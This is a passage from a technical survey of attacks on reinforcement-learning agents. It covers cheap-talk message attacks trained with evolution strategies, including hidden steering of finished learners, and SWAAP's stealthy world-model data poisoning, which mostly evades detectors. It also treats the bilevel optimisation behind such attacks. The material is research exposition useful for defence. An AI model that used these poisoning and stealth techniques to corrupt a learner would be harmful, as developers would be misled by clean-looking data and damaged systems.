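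The attacker can also use the message to help the learner. If the message is the correct value of each state, the learner can get every estimate right by putting a weight of 1 on the message and 0 on everything else. It then has one weight to learn instead of one for each state. Lu, Willi and colleagues report that some attackers in their experiments interfered with the learner's function approximation, and others supplied useful features.

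### A fresh learner for every score

The message function is itself a neural network, with parameters φ. Two nested loops train it. One pass of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Make many slightly different copies of φ by adding random noise.
2. For each copy, create a fresh learner and train it from start to finish with that copy's messages. This training is the inner loop.
3. Give each copy a score, J, based on how its learner did.
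4. Move φ towards the copies with good scores, and start again with new learners.

To influence training, Lu, Willi and colleagues set J to the learner's mean reward over its entire training run. An *adversary* tries to minimize J, and an *ally* tries to maximize it.

Each attack round here lasts for a learner's whole training, and the tweak is the message function. Nothing carries over from one learner to the next, so the attacker has no changing learner to track at the upper level. This makes the problem bilevel optimisation rather than a sequential decision problem. Unlike in the one-shot attacks on tables, J comes from real training runs, with random starting weights and limited experience.

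### Improving the attacker without differentiating through training

The obvious way to improve φ is to calculate the derivative of J with respect to it. That derivative has to pass through every update the learner makes, because a message early in training affects the weights, which affect the next batch of experience, and so on. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that such gradients can explode over long runs because learning amplifies small disturbances. For instance, if each update magnified a disturbance by 0.1%, 10,000 updates would magnify it about 22,000 times.

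Researchers often cut the calculation off after a fixed number of updates. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this biases the result. The bias is a problem for an attacker because the cutoff removes long-term effects.

Lu, Willi and colleagues use *evolution strategies* instead, a family of methods from the 1970s that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, adapted to large neural networks. The method needs only the scores. If copy i has parameters φ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise, the estimated gradient is

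g = (1/nσ) Σ over i of Jᵢ εᵢ,

where n is the number of copies. To see why this works, suppose σ is small, so that J(φ + σε) is roughly J(φ) + σ ε·∇J. Multiply this by ε/σ and average over many draws. The first term disappears because ε averages to zero. The second leaves ∇J, because the entries of ε are independent and each has a variance of 1. With a larger σ, the method follows the gradient of a blurred version of J. The blurring helps when a tiny change in the messages can tip a learner from success to failure.

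Suppose an attacker has a single parameter, currently 0.5. It tries 0.6 on one learner and 0.4 on another, and they score 130 and 110 respectively. The estimated slope is (130 − 110)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 100, so an adversary would lower the parameter and an ally would raise it.

But the two learners also started with different random weights. Suppose that scores under identical messages have a standard deviation of 30. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 42, so a difference of 20 could easily be due to chance. Averaging over 100 pairs of runs reduces the standard deviation to about 4. One update of one parameter therefore takes 200 complete training runs, and 300 updates would take 60,000. At one minute per run, running them one after another would take six weeks.

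### Running the learners in parallel

The 200 runs in a batch are independent. If they all run at once and each still takes a minute, the training time falls from six weeks to five hours, but the total amount of computing stays the same.

Salimans and colleagues scaled up this approach in a setting where each score comes from a single episode rather than a learner's whole training. They split the work among parallel processes called workers. The random numbers were set in advance, so each worker could reconstruct the others' noise and the workers only had to exchange scores. With 1,440 workers, the method trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. Salimans and colleagues also tested noise in pairs, ε and −ε, as in the example above, and replaced the scores with their ranks so that one extreme score could not dominate an update.

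A single graphics processor can do much of the same work. Goldie and colleagues point out that all the copies run the same sequence of operations on different numbers, which is easy to do in parallel on such a chip. By contrast, candidates written as separate programs each follow their own sequence. *EvoRL* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that runs both the learners and the evolutionary search in this way, and keeps the learners' stored experience in the processor's own memory because moving data back and forth is slow.

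Like TEPA's attacker, this one has to train on proxy learners before the real attack. The approach suits small simulated tasks that finish quickly, but it would need far more computing time against a learner whose training takes days.

### Results on three control tasks

Lu, Willi and colleagues tested their attackers on CartPole, Pendulum and Reacher. In Pendulum, the learner has to balance a pendulum upright, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a blue circle.

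| Task | Learner trained with an ally | Learner trained with an adversary | Attacker's goal when steering a finished learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | balances the pole for 200 steps, the maximum | balances the pole, but often hits the edge of the track before 200 steps | keep the cart at a chosen place |
| Pendulum | balances it upright | spins it | hold it at a different angle |
| Reacher | reaches the blue circle | spins instead of heading for the circle | reach a yellow circle |

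The adversary's learners did learn something, but they seem to have settled on strategies that were well short of the best, though better than nearby alternatives. On CartPole, the learner had learned to balance the pole but not to keep the cart on the track.

An adversary could also lower the mean reward over training, J, by delaying a learner that eventually does well. A learner that earned nothing for the first half of training and the maximum for the second would have the same J as one that earned half the maximum throughout. In these tasks, the behaviour of the trained learners shows that at least some of the harm lasted to the end of training.

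Lu, Willi and colleagues also observed that the learner's actions were closely correlated with the messages, and took this as a sign that the messages influenced its policy. The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because the message and the action both depend on the state and could be correlated even if the learner ignored the message.

The steering experiment is a better test. The attacker has one message function for training and another for afterwards, and the outer loop optimises the two together. The attacker gets one attempt with the second function on each trained learner. That function has no access to the learner's parameters, so it cannot be tuned to that learner beforehand.

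The learners generally did well at their ordinary task while they received the training messages. When the messages changed, they began to pursue the attacker's goal instead. The state, the rewards and the learners' weights stayed the same, so the messages must have caused the change in behaviour.

A developer who looked only at performance during training would have no reason to suspect this attack. Daze, the attack by an untrusted simulator, also leaves the learner with a hidden response to a later input, but it takes control away from the learner during training, while the cheap-talk attacker lets the learner's actions work normally. A developer who knows which inputs an outsider controls can stop the attack in its pure form by simply removing them, since by definition they add nothing to the rest of the observation. Identifying those inputs is harder, particularly when some redundant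 inputs help the learner, as the ally's did.

### One score per run or one per round

An attacker that receives a reward after every round has to work out which of its changes caused a later result. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by using one set of attacker parameters for an entire run and scoring the whole set on that run's results.

Salimans and colleagues show the advantage of this by comparing evolution strategies with policy-gradient methods, which add randomness to each action instead. The simplest policy-gradient estimate multiplies the total return by a sum with one random term per action. If these terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to their number, so an attack with 1,500 rounds gives an estimate with about 100 times the variance of one with 15. Evolution strategies draw their noise once per run, so the variance of the corresponding term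 does not grow with the number of rounds.

Discounting helps a per-round attacker by shortening the period over which it has to assign credit, but it also gives little weight to slow effects. At TEPA's discount factor of 0.95, a result 50 rounds later counts for less than 8% of an immediate one. A critic network, like those in TD3 and γDDPG, also reduces the variance, but it can introduce bias if its estimates are wrong. Scoring the whole run requires neither discounting nor a critic, and it can measure outcomes that exist only at the end, such as how a finished learner responds to new messages.

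Evolution strategies waste most of the information in a run. In a 15-round attack, a per-round attacker gets 15 records, each linking a tweak to what the learner did next, while evolution strategies reduce the whole run to one number. In the 2017 tests on Atari games, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, a standard policy-gradient method, to match its final performance on most games. An attacker that needs more data must put the learner through more complete training runs.

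The method can also scale badly with the number of parameters, since it only measures how J changes in randomly chosen directions. For general problems without smooth gradients, theory suggests that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the network. For example, duplicating every input gives a network twice as many weights but doesn't make it harder to train.

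The timing of the attacker's scores is independent of whether it reacts to the learner. The cheap-talk attacker cannot react because it does not observe what the learner does. But evolution strategies could also train a network that, like TEPA's, takes the learner's policy as input every round and chooses a tweak. The network's score would be the total cost over all rounds.

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) is a 2022 method for influencing other learners in games. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its state as the two players' current policies, its action as a new policy for the shaping player, and its reward as what that player earns in the next episode. This upper-level decision process gives a reward every round, and its designers could train it with either evolution strategies or PPO, so the choice of reward timing did not determine the training method. The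 shaping player influences its opponent only by changing its own behaviour, much like the peer in Mohammadi and colleagues' attacks, and it aims to earn more rather than to impose a target policy.

### Later work with learning runs as the unit

DUOS, a method by Lee and colleagues that appeared in November 2026, still takes the whole learning run into account but recovers some of the information lost when a run is reduced to a single score. It trains an update rule for a player whose opponents may also be learning. A training lifetime consists of 100 matches, and the rule changes the player's policy after each one.

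During training, DUOS adds random noise to each of these changes. It credits each change only with the results of later matches, so earlier results don't add noise to its score. It also runs four lifetimes from the same starting policies and compares each with the average of the other three. If the matches after a change were worth 2.4 in one lifetime and 2.0 on average in the others, the rule becomes more likely to make that change again. Like evolution strategies, DUOS doesn't need to differentiate through either player's learning. By Salimans and colleagues' argument, adding noise in every match should bring back the variance that grows with the length of the run. Crediting changes only with later results and comparing lifetimes both help to reduce that variance.

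DUOS had the highest average normalised score in tournaments on five games, including the iterated prisoner's dilemma. After training, it used only its own experience and payoffs, whereas some of its competitors could read their opponents' policies or parameters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends this research to agents built on language models.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) returns to attackers and trains them together with a defence. Its main learner is a transformer that adapts to a new task from the experience in its input, without changing its weights, so a complete learning run takes much less computation than training a network from scratch. For comparison, the experimenters also trained attackers against Q-learning and a policy-gradient method, which both needed 100 episodes to settle in the navigation tasks before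 evaluation.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number or length of the runs, but so far they have done this to design better learning algorithms, not attacks. In the comparison by Goldie and colleagues, a language model writes new algorithms as code after seeing how earlier ones performed. Such searches typically test tens of candidates, while an earlier evolutionary search over programs tested 30,000 for a single result. The language model did well as long as it had a good algorithm to start from. For reward attacks, that starting point might be Zhang and colleagues' hand-designed fast adaptive attack.

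*EVOM* (2026) also uses a language model to propose candidates, which are designs for the learner's neural networks. It scores each with a short training run, and only the best candidates get a full run. Testing 200 candidates with runs a tenth of the usual length, then giving the top ten full runs, would take as much computing as 30 full runs. An attacker who used this method could miss attacks whose effects appear late in training.

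Differentiating through a complete training run has become practical for some supervised problems. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used such gradients to poison the training data of an image classifier that normally reached 92.4% accuracy. The attack reduced its accuracy by 14%, compared with less than 1% for the best earlier method. The researchers first had to modify the training algorithm so that its outcome varied smoothly with the data, because the gradients were not usable otherwise. The poisoned data also reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained with an unmodified algorithm, from 92.8% to 82.6%. A classifier's training data do not depend on what it learns, so the gradients do not have to account for a policy that changes the data it will see next.

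## Corrupting a learned model of the environment

The metagradient attack on an image classifier had to differentiate through a complete training run. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, published in June 2026, Hu, Sun and Zheng poison a reinforcement learner's data without doing that. Their learner plans with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. The attack, SWAAP, falsifies some of the data that the learner uses to update this model, and leaves the real environment unchanged.

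### A learner that plans ahead

Most of the tests use the learner TD-MPC2. It compresses each observation into a list of 512 numbers, and its world model predicts how this list will change. Before every action, the learner considers 512 sequences of three actions each. A trained policy generates 24 of them, and the rest start out random. The learner uses the model to predict where each sequence leads, refines the promising ones, and carries out the first action of the best one.

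The model learns by reducing the squared difference between the next states it predicts and those in its data, but a small average error does not guarantee good plans. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Lambert and colleagues changed only the last layer of a CartPole model. The learner became much worse at the task, although the model fitted its validation data as well as before.

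SWAAP's attacker can only reach the model through data, whereas Lambert and colleagues could edit it directly. A developer trains a world model on a large dataset and then regularly fine-tunes it on new experience, for example from a robot in use. The attacker has access to the new data, perhaps through a compromised logging service, and may replace the next state in a limited share of the records. It leaves the starting state, the action and the reward unchanged. The attack is white-box with respect to the learner, because the attacker knows the model's design, its weights and how the developer fine-tunes it. The attacker does not need the environment's equations, but it can collect experience in a clean copy of the environment.

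The attacker wants to lower the learner's return and has no target policy. Hu and colleagues point out that a given bad policy may not be optimal under any model close to the real dynamics, so an attacker who targeted that policy might have no inconspicuous way to teach it.

### Data, model and policy

Let P be the real dynamics, ψ the parameters of the world model and θ those of the learner's policy. J(P, θ) is the return the policy earns in reality, and J(ψ, θ) is the return it would earn if the model were correct. The attacker chooses a falsified dataset D̃ to solve

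min over D̃ of J(P, θ\*(ψ)) + λL(ψ),

subject to three conditions:

- ψ is the model that results from fine-tuning on D̃.
- θ\*(ψ) maximises J(ψ, θ) over all policies.
- D̃ differs from the true data in at most a fixed share of the next states.

L(ψ) measures how far the model's predictions are from the real dynamics, and the weight λ sets how much this error matters to the attacker. The learner maximises the return its model predicts, while the attacker minimises the return the learner gets in the real environment.

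For example, suppose a robot chooses a speed θ, and its model predicts a return of ψθ − θ². The true value of ψ is 2, so the best speed is 1 and the return is 1. If the attacker raises ψ to 4, the best speed according to the model is 2. The model predicts a return of 4 at that speed, but the real return is 2 × 2 − 2² = 0. In general, the real return after the attacker sets ψ is 1 − (ψ − 2)²/4. Suppose the penalty for distorting the model is λL, with L = (ψ − 2)². The attack is then worthwhile only when λ is below 1/4, because above that the penalty outweighs the damage.

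Testing every candidate dataset would be far too slow, so SWAAP splits the problem in two. The first stage looks for a harmful model as if the attacker could set ψ directly:

min over ψ of J(P, θ\*(ψ)) + λL(ψ).

The first stage has the same form as the one-shot attacks on small tabular problems, but it uses a neural network instead of a table and has no target policy to turn the learner's maximisation into a list of inequalities. In the second stage, the attacker looks for data that will move the learner's model towards the result of the first.

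### Why the obvious gradient is expensive

The attacker could try to improve ψ by gradient descent. The model affects the real return only through the learner's response, so the attacker needs to know how θ\*(ψ) changes with ψ. *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard way to calculate this.

At the learner's best response, the imagined return is flat in θ, so its first derivative with respect to θ is zero. This has to remain true as ψ changes. Differentiating the condition with respect to ψ gives

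∇²_θψ J + ∇²_θθ J · (dθ\*/dψ) = 0.

The first term measures how a change in the model changes the slope of the learner's objective. The Hessian matrix ∇²_θθ J describes how sharply the objective curves around its peak. The more sharply it curves, the less a given change in slope moves the peak. In the robot example, the first term is 1 and the second derivative is −2, so dθ\*/dψ is 1/2. This matches the derivative of the best speed, ψ/2.

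With one parameter, this takes a single division, but with n parameters, the Hessian is an n × n matrix and the attacker must solve a system of n linear equations. For a policy with a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries. The resulting gradient, called a *hypergradient*, also changes with every update to ψ, so the attacker must repeat the calculation each time.

To avoid writing the matrix down, some methods solve the system approximately by multiplying the Hessian by one vector after another, and others differentiate through a limited number of the learner's training steps. Ye and colleagues note that both need many such products per update and are slow on large problems. The formula also assumes that the learner has exactly one best response, which is rarely guaranteed with neural networks.

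### Keeping the policy close to the best attainable

The method that Ye and colleagues propose, BOME, needs only first derivatives. It treats the policy θ as something the attacker can choose, and adds a condition that the policy must be as good as any other under the model. Applied to SWAAP, the problem becomes

min over ψ and θ of J(P, θ) + λL(ψ), subject to q(ψ, θ) ≤ 0,

where q(ψ, θ) = [max over θ′ of J(ψ, θ′)] − J(ψ, θ).

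The gap q is how much imagined return the learner would lose by following θ instead of its best policy. It is never negative, so the condition holds only when θ is a best response.

The attacker still has to find the best response, but no longer has to know how that response changes with ψ. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of the best attainable return with respect to ψ equals the slope of J with the best policy held fixed. A small change in ψ shifts the best policy, but the return is flat at its peak, so the shift has no first-order effect. In the robot example, the best imagined return is ψ²/4, whose slope is ψ/2. Differentiating ψθ − θ² with respect to ψ, with the speed θ held fixed, gives θ, which is also ψ/2 at the best speed.

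Each update changes the model and the policy together. Writing f for the attacker's objective and ξ for the step size, it is

(ψ, θ) ← (ψ, θ) − ξ(∇f + κ∇q).

The weight κ on ∇q is zero if following ∇f alone would already shrink the gap fast enough. Otherwise, κ is the smallest value that makes the gap shrink at a set rate.

Suppose the search for a harmful model of the robot has reached ψ = 3 and θ = 1.5, with λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1. The robot's speed is the best one under this model, so q is zero and the attacker follows its own objective. It raises the speed to 1.6, which lowers the real return, and moves ψ slightly back towards the truth, to 2.98. The speed is now too high for the model, whose best speed is 1.49. With BOME's default settings, the next step leaves the speed almost unchanged and raises ψ to about 3.02, which makes the harmful speed look better under the model.

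In SWAAP, the attacker approximates the best response with 30 steps of policy training in the current model. It then estimates the gradients by running the improved policy in the model, the current policy in the model, and the current policy in the real environment. The first stage took one to two hours on a workstation with a single graphics processor.

Ye and colleagues prove, under certain smoothness conditions, that their method approaches a point where no small change improves the attack, but this point may be far from the best attack. The condition on q also lacks the margin that the one-shot attacks on tables use to rule out ties, so the real learner may pick a less harmful policy than the one the attacker calculated. To test the models that the search produced, Hu and colleagues let the learner plan with them in the real environment, then used the results to choose a target.

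### How the imagined return depends on the model

To shrink the gap q by changing the model, the attacker has to know how ψ affects the imagined return of a given policy. The *transition-gradient theorem* gives the answer for a model that predicts probabilities. For an episode of T steps,

∇_ψ J(ψ, θ) = E[ Σ from t = 0 to T − 1 of γᵗ (r_t + γV_{t+1}(s_{t+1})) ∇_ψ log P_ψ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ].

Here r_t is the reward for the step and V_{t+1} is the return the policy can expect from then on. The expectation is over episodes the policy plays out inside the model. For each transition in an episode, the last factor is the direction in which to change ψ to make that transition more likely, and the formula weights this direction by the return that followed. Raising the imagined return therefore means making transitions into good states more likely and transitions into bad states less likely.

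Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability p and to a state worth 2 otherwise, with no immediate reward or discounting. The action is worth 2 + 8p, so the gradient with respect to p is 8. At p = 0.5, a sampled move to the good state contributes 10/0.5 = 20 to the estimate and a move to the bad state contributes −2/0.5 = −4. Their average is 8. The attacker can get this estimate by running the model. It doesn't have to work out how changing p affects which states the learner visits later, because V already includes everything that follows.

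The theorem closely resembles the one behind policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities of actions instead of next states. It also predates the attack. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018), in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, proved a version for a supervisor who helps the learner by adjusting its environment, for example by choosing a racing car's stability settings. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the name "transition gradient theorem" for a result that helps find the worst dynamics for a given policy.

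*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses nearly the same formula to make learners more cautious. The learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Its world model is trained to lower the policy's imagined return while still fitting the data, so the model becomes pessimistic about situations that the data do not cover, and the learner avoids them. SWAAP's attacker instead lowers the real return, which a model can do by being too optimistic. The robot with ψ = 4 expected four times the return it could get with a correct model.

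Rigter and colleagues also show how to make the estimate less noisy by subtracting the action's average value from each return. In the example above, that value is 6. The two contributions become (10 − 6)/0.5 = 8 and −(2 − 6)/0.5 = 8, so every sample gives the right answer.

TD-MPC2's model predicts a single next state rather than a set of probabilities, so the theorem does not apply to it as stated. Hu and colleagues derive a second version for such models and use it in their experiments. This version uses how the return would change if the predicted state moved slightly, and how ψ would have to change to move that state.

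### Reaching the chosen model through data

In the second stage, the attacker picks the records that disagree most with the target model. It adjusts their next states until ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset would move the learner's model roughly toward the target. It also tries to keep each change about as large as the model's normal prediction errors. This took about ten minutes.

The altered records looked much like clean ones, and the detectors Hu and colleagues tried missed most of them unless the attacker gave up stealth for greater damage. The fine-tuned models were easier to distinguish from clean models because their predictions were noticeably less accurate on most tasks.

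In the main experiments, the attacker changes TD-MPC2's compressed states, which assumes that the developer stores the data in that form. An attacker with access only to camera images or sensor readings would have to find inputs that compress to the desired states. Hu and colleagues made a first attempt at this, using a model trained on one robot-arm task to prepare data for a learner trained on many. The learner's average return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on that task and from 1,290 to 1,064 on another. These figures are rough because returns varied widely between episodes.

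### Effect on the learner's return

The world model had trained on a million clean transitions before the attack. The developer then fine-tuned it on 5,000 more, and the attacker could alter a tenth of these. Hu and colleagues tested 12 simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each.

They compared SWAAP with two alternatives. One skips the first stage and uses the second stage to aim at randomly altered next states. The other installs the target model directly, which requires the ability to overwrite the learner's model.

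| Task | No attack | Random targets | SWAAP | Target model installed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Humanoid-run | 584 | 567 | 515 | 189 |
| Dog-walk | 798 | 794 | 748 | 523 |
| Dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Pen-twirl-hard | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 2,743 |
| Reach-hard | 743 | 664 | 606 | 410 |
| Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
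| Soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| Lift-cube | 193 | 178 | 175 | 136 |
| Pick-cube | 161 | 158 | 147 | 117 |
| Stack-cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

SWAAP lowered the average return on every task, by between 4% (cheetah-run) and 25% (dog-run). The losses were moderate partly because Hu and colleagues chose settings that put stealth ahead of damage. In a further test on humanoid-walk with less emphasis on stealth, the average return fell to 521, although it varied widely between episodes.

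The first stage usually made the attack more effective. On dog-run, SWAAP lowered the return by 159, while random targets lowered it by only 30. But on push, random targets did more damage than SWAAP, and almost as much as installing the target model. The two kinds of poisoning produced about equally inaccurate models. Perhaps almost any error of that size disrupts planning on this task, so choosing the target carefully adds little. Random targets also did slightly more damage on stack-cube, but the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. According to Hu and colleagues, the damage from random targets levels off as the attacker cares less about stealth, while the damage from SWAAP generally keeps growing.

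Planning further ahead made the learner more vulnerable. On humanoid-walk, the attack reduced the learner's return from 855 to 594 when it planned three steps ahead, and from 687 to 49 when it planned six. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors in the model build up over a longer plan. These figures come from only ten episodes each, but the difference is very large.

Hu and colleagues also tried the attack on DINO-WM, a world model that works from images. Data poisoning lowered the learner's success rate on the Push-T task from 92% to 77%, while installing the target model directly lowered it to 72%.

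### What the two stages lose by working separately

On humanoid-walk, installing the target model lowered the return by 561, while poisoning the data to approximate that model lowered it by 93, about a sixth as much. On dog-run, data poisoning lowered the return a little over two fifths as much as installing the target model did.

Part of this gap would exist no matter how well the attacker planned, because it can alter only some of the records and tries to keep the changes small. On humanoid-walk, these limits seem to explain much of the gap. When Hu and colleagues let the attacker alter 30% of the records in a separate test, the return fell to 242, below the 307 from direct installation.

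The rest of the gap comes from solving the two stages separately. The first stage searches for a model that is harmful and close to the real dynamics, without checking whether the available data could produce it. Suppose model A would lower the return by 60 and model B by 40. If the attacker can install a model directly, A is the better choice. But if the data can reproduce B completely, and can move the learner only far enough towards A to lower its return by 10, the attacker should aim for B. SWAAP's first stage would still choose A, and the second stage cannot reject it.

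The results on pen-twirl-hard fit this explanation. Data poisoning did nearly as much damage as direct installation, but the resulting model was less accurate than the target, with an average prediction error of about 10% instead of 7%. Hu and colleagues found that SWAAP's trade-off between damage and accuracy was worse than direct installation's on this task across a range of settings, but that the two trade-offs were similar on humanoid-walk.

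Falling short of the target does not always hurt the attacker. On soccer, data poisoning lowered the return to 1,479, while direct installation lowered it to 1,555, and the poisoned model was also closer to the real dynamics. The difference in return is small and could be due to chance. If it is real, the first stage failed to find a model that was better for the attacker in both respects, and the second stage produced one by accident.

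The attacker also cannot simply copy the target model's predictions into the data. When Hu and colleagues did this on humanoid-walk, the return fell only to 727, compared with 521 for SWAAP in the same test. A few hundred copied predictions are not enough to make a network reproduce the target model, because the network also has to fit the clean records. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the target and the data together, but this would bring back the full three-part problem, which they split up to make it solvable.

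### One update or many

SWAAP's attacker acts once, by preparing a dataset, and the attack ends after the developer fine-tunes the model on it once. The attacker computes the dataset over many iterations, but the real learner does not change during them. The upper level is therefore a bilevel optimisation problem and not itself a Markov decision process.

The attack would become a bi-level Markov decision process if the attacker could falsify data before each of a series of updates. The attacker's state would then include the learner's model, policy and stored data. A tweak would be a set of altered records, and an attack round would consist of one update and the collection of new experience. Wang and colleagues note that the SWAAP experiments show the effect of a compromised update but do not test repeated cycles.

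A series of updates could help the attacker reach a model that is too far away to reach in a single update, but it could also undo the attack. In a test on humanoid-walk, Hu and colleagues kept the number of altered records at 500 and increased the fine-tuning dataset from 5,000 records to 25,000. The return after the attack rose from 521 to 679 because the additional clean records diluted the false ones. New experience might be an even better remedy than more of the old data. When a learner acts on a false prediction, it observes what really happens, so its next dataset will contain a true record of the situation the attacker misrepresented, unless the attacker falsifies that record too.

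## How the cases differ, and why the nested problem is hard

All seven cases put a learner inside an attacker's decision problem, but they differ in how much of the learning process the attacker can see and respond to.

| Case | What the attacker alters | How often | What the attacker sees | How it solves the upper level | Largest environment tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment poisoning (Rakhsha and colleagues) | rewards or transition probabilities | once | true rewards and transitions | convex optimisation, partly approximate for transitions | 100 states |
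| Adaptive reward poisoning (Zhang and colleagues) | rewards | every step | the learner's Q-table and the environment | a hand-made strategy, TD3, or both | 10 × 10 grid; CartPole with most of the network frozen |
| TEPA | terrain | every round | the learner's policy or behaviour, and the dynamics | TD3 or a deep Q-network | 6 × 6 grid |
| DBB-EPA | terrain or wind | every round | the learner's states and actions | deep reinforcement learning on a learned summary | LunarLander |
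| Group attack and γDDPG | terrain | every round | the last action in each cell, and the dynamics | deep reinforcement learning | small grids (4 × 4 for γDDPG) |
| Cheap talk | extra inputs | one message function per run | the environment's state | evolution strategies over whole runs | Reacher (robot arm) |
| SWAAP | recorded next states | once | the world model's weights and training method | first-order bilevel optimisation, then a search for data | simulated humanoid and dog |

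The table describes the attacker's access in words because researchers use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" differently. For example, Bector and colleagues call the 2020 attack by Rakhsha and colleagues white-box, although it works without knowing the learner's algorithm. They call their own attack black-box, although it uses the environment's transition probabilities.

Attacks that plan a response to the learner's progress have mostly been tested on small grids. LunarLander is the main exception, but the evidence of success there depends on the attacker's own encoder. Two attacks tested on simulated robots avoid the sequential problem, since one fixes its messages before training and the other prepares a single dataset. Sun and colleagues attacked simulated robots repeatedly during training, but their attacker planned only for the next update.

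### Attacking a policy that no longer changes

A program that has stopped learning is much easier to attack well. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* divides each time step into four moments: the environment enters a state, the victim receives an observation, it picks an action, and it receives a reward. At each moment, the attacker may replace the true state, observation, action or reward with one from a list of changes that would not raise suspicion. The attacker's state is what has happened so far in the current step. If there are finitely many possible rewards, the number of these states is polynomial in the size of the environment, so standard planning methods find the best attack in polynomial time. An attacker that knows neither the environment nor the victim's policy can still learn the attack with ordinary reinforcement learning.

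The result extends to policies with a memory, but the attacker's state must include the history the policy uses. The size of the problem is then polynomial in the size of the policy when the policy is written as a list with one entry for each possible history. In principle, a learner is such a policy, because its current behaviour depends on everything it has experienced. But its list would be far too long to write out. If each step can turn out in ten ways, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories after 1,000 steps. Sequential attacks use a Q-table or a set of network weights as their state because it is a far shorter description of the same history.

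The paper's experiment tests optimal attacks on a victim that has 20 steps to cross a 10 × 10 grid. The victim earns 1 for each step it spends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a cell of lava. Without an attack, its best policy scores 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored corners of the grid. Falsifying what the victim sees lowers its score to −100, changing its actions lowers it to −160, and moving it directly to other cells lowers it only to 0.

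A victim that expects an attack has a harder problem than the attacker. The paper proves that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. If the attacker cannot do this and the number of steps is fixed, the victim can work backwards from the last step. At each step, it calculates the attacker's best response to each possible action, then picks the action with the best resulting outcome. In the grid, the defended victim walked between the two unmonitored corners and still scored 3. This method protects a finished policy, but it would not help a learner identify falsified rewards during training.

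### Each attempt takes a stretch of training

When the learner updates, the attacker has to run a learner to see what a tweak does. If each learner took a day to train, the roughly 300 practice attacks that DBB-EPA needed on a small grid would take most of a year, unless the attacker could run them in parallel.

*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor et al., 2024) describes a way to reduce this computation when the upper level controls how the learner trains. An attacker has this control over its proxy learners but not over the real learner.

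Suppose the attacker wants to know how a small change to the environment would affect its objective, and let g_k be its estimate after the learner has made k × 2ᵏ updates. The estimate improves with training, and the attacker wants g₁₀, which takes 10,240 updates. It can write

g₁₀ = g₁ + (g₂ − g₁) + (g₃ − g₂) + … + (g₁₀ − g₉).

The attacker calculates only one difference, picked at random, and divides it by the probability of picking it. On average, g₁ plus the result equals g₁₀. The attacker picks each difference about half as often as the one before. About half the time it picks the first, which takes 8 updates, and it needs the full 10,240 only about once in 500 tries. The average is about 108 updates.

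The drawback is noise, because the rare long runs get so much weight. With K levels instead of ten, the average number of updates falls from the order of K × 2ᴷ to K², while the variance grows in proportion to K. Thoma and colleagues prove both results for a form of tabular Q-learning. The method also assumes that the attacker cares only about the policy the learner is approaching, so it would need changes to work for an attacker that exploits the learner's mistakes along the way.

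### The learner's policy is not its whole state

A deep Q-network also learns from old experience stored in its replay buffer. If the buffer holds 10,000 steps and an attack round lasts 1,000, after one round in a new wind, 90% of the stored data still come from the old wind. The learner may need several rounds to respond fully. An attacker that sees only the policy could mistake this delay for failure and change the wind again.

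The method that adjusts the network's weights also retains information about past updates. Many such methods use momentum, which adds a fraction of each update to the next. If that fraction is 0.9 and a weight has just moved by 1 unit, it will move another 9 units in total even if later data contribute nothing to the movement.

The exploration schedule matters too. Two Q-learners can have the same table, but one may explore in 10% of its steps and the other in 1%. If the attacker improves an action that both avoid, the second learner will take about ten times as long to try it.

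An attacker that sees only the learner's policy or behaviour could infer some of this information by remembering how the learner responded in earlier rounds, but this would make its own state larger and its strategy harder to train.

### Small changes that have no effect

In the two-action example, the smallest attack first lowers the reward for a by just over 1.0. This halves the learner's estimate for a, but the learner still takes a. An attacker that could see only the learner's choices would see no difference between this reduction and doing nothing.

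A greedy policy switches abruptly when two of its estimates cross and otherwise stays the same. The slope of the attacker's objective is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show gradient methods how to improve the attack. Much of the theory avoids this problem with *entropy regularisation*, which gives the learner a bonus for keeping its choices random. The best policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where λ sets the size of the bonus. Under this policy, a fully trained learner in the two-action example picks b with the following probabilities.

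| λ | True gap of 0.6 between a and b | Gap reduced to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻²⁴ % | about 10⁻²⁰ % |

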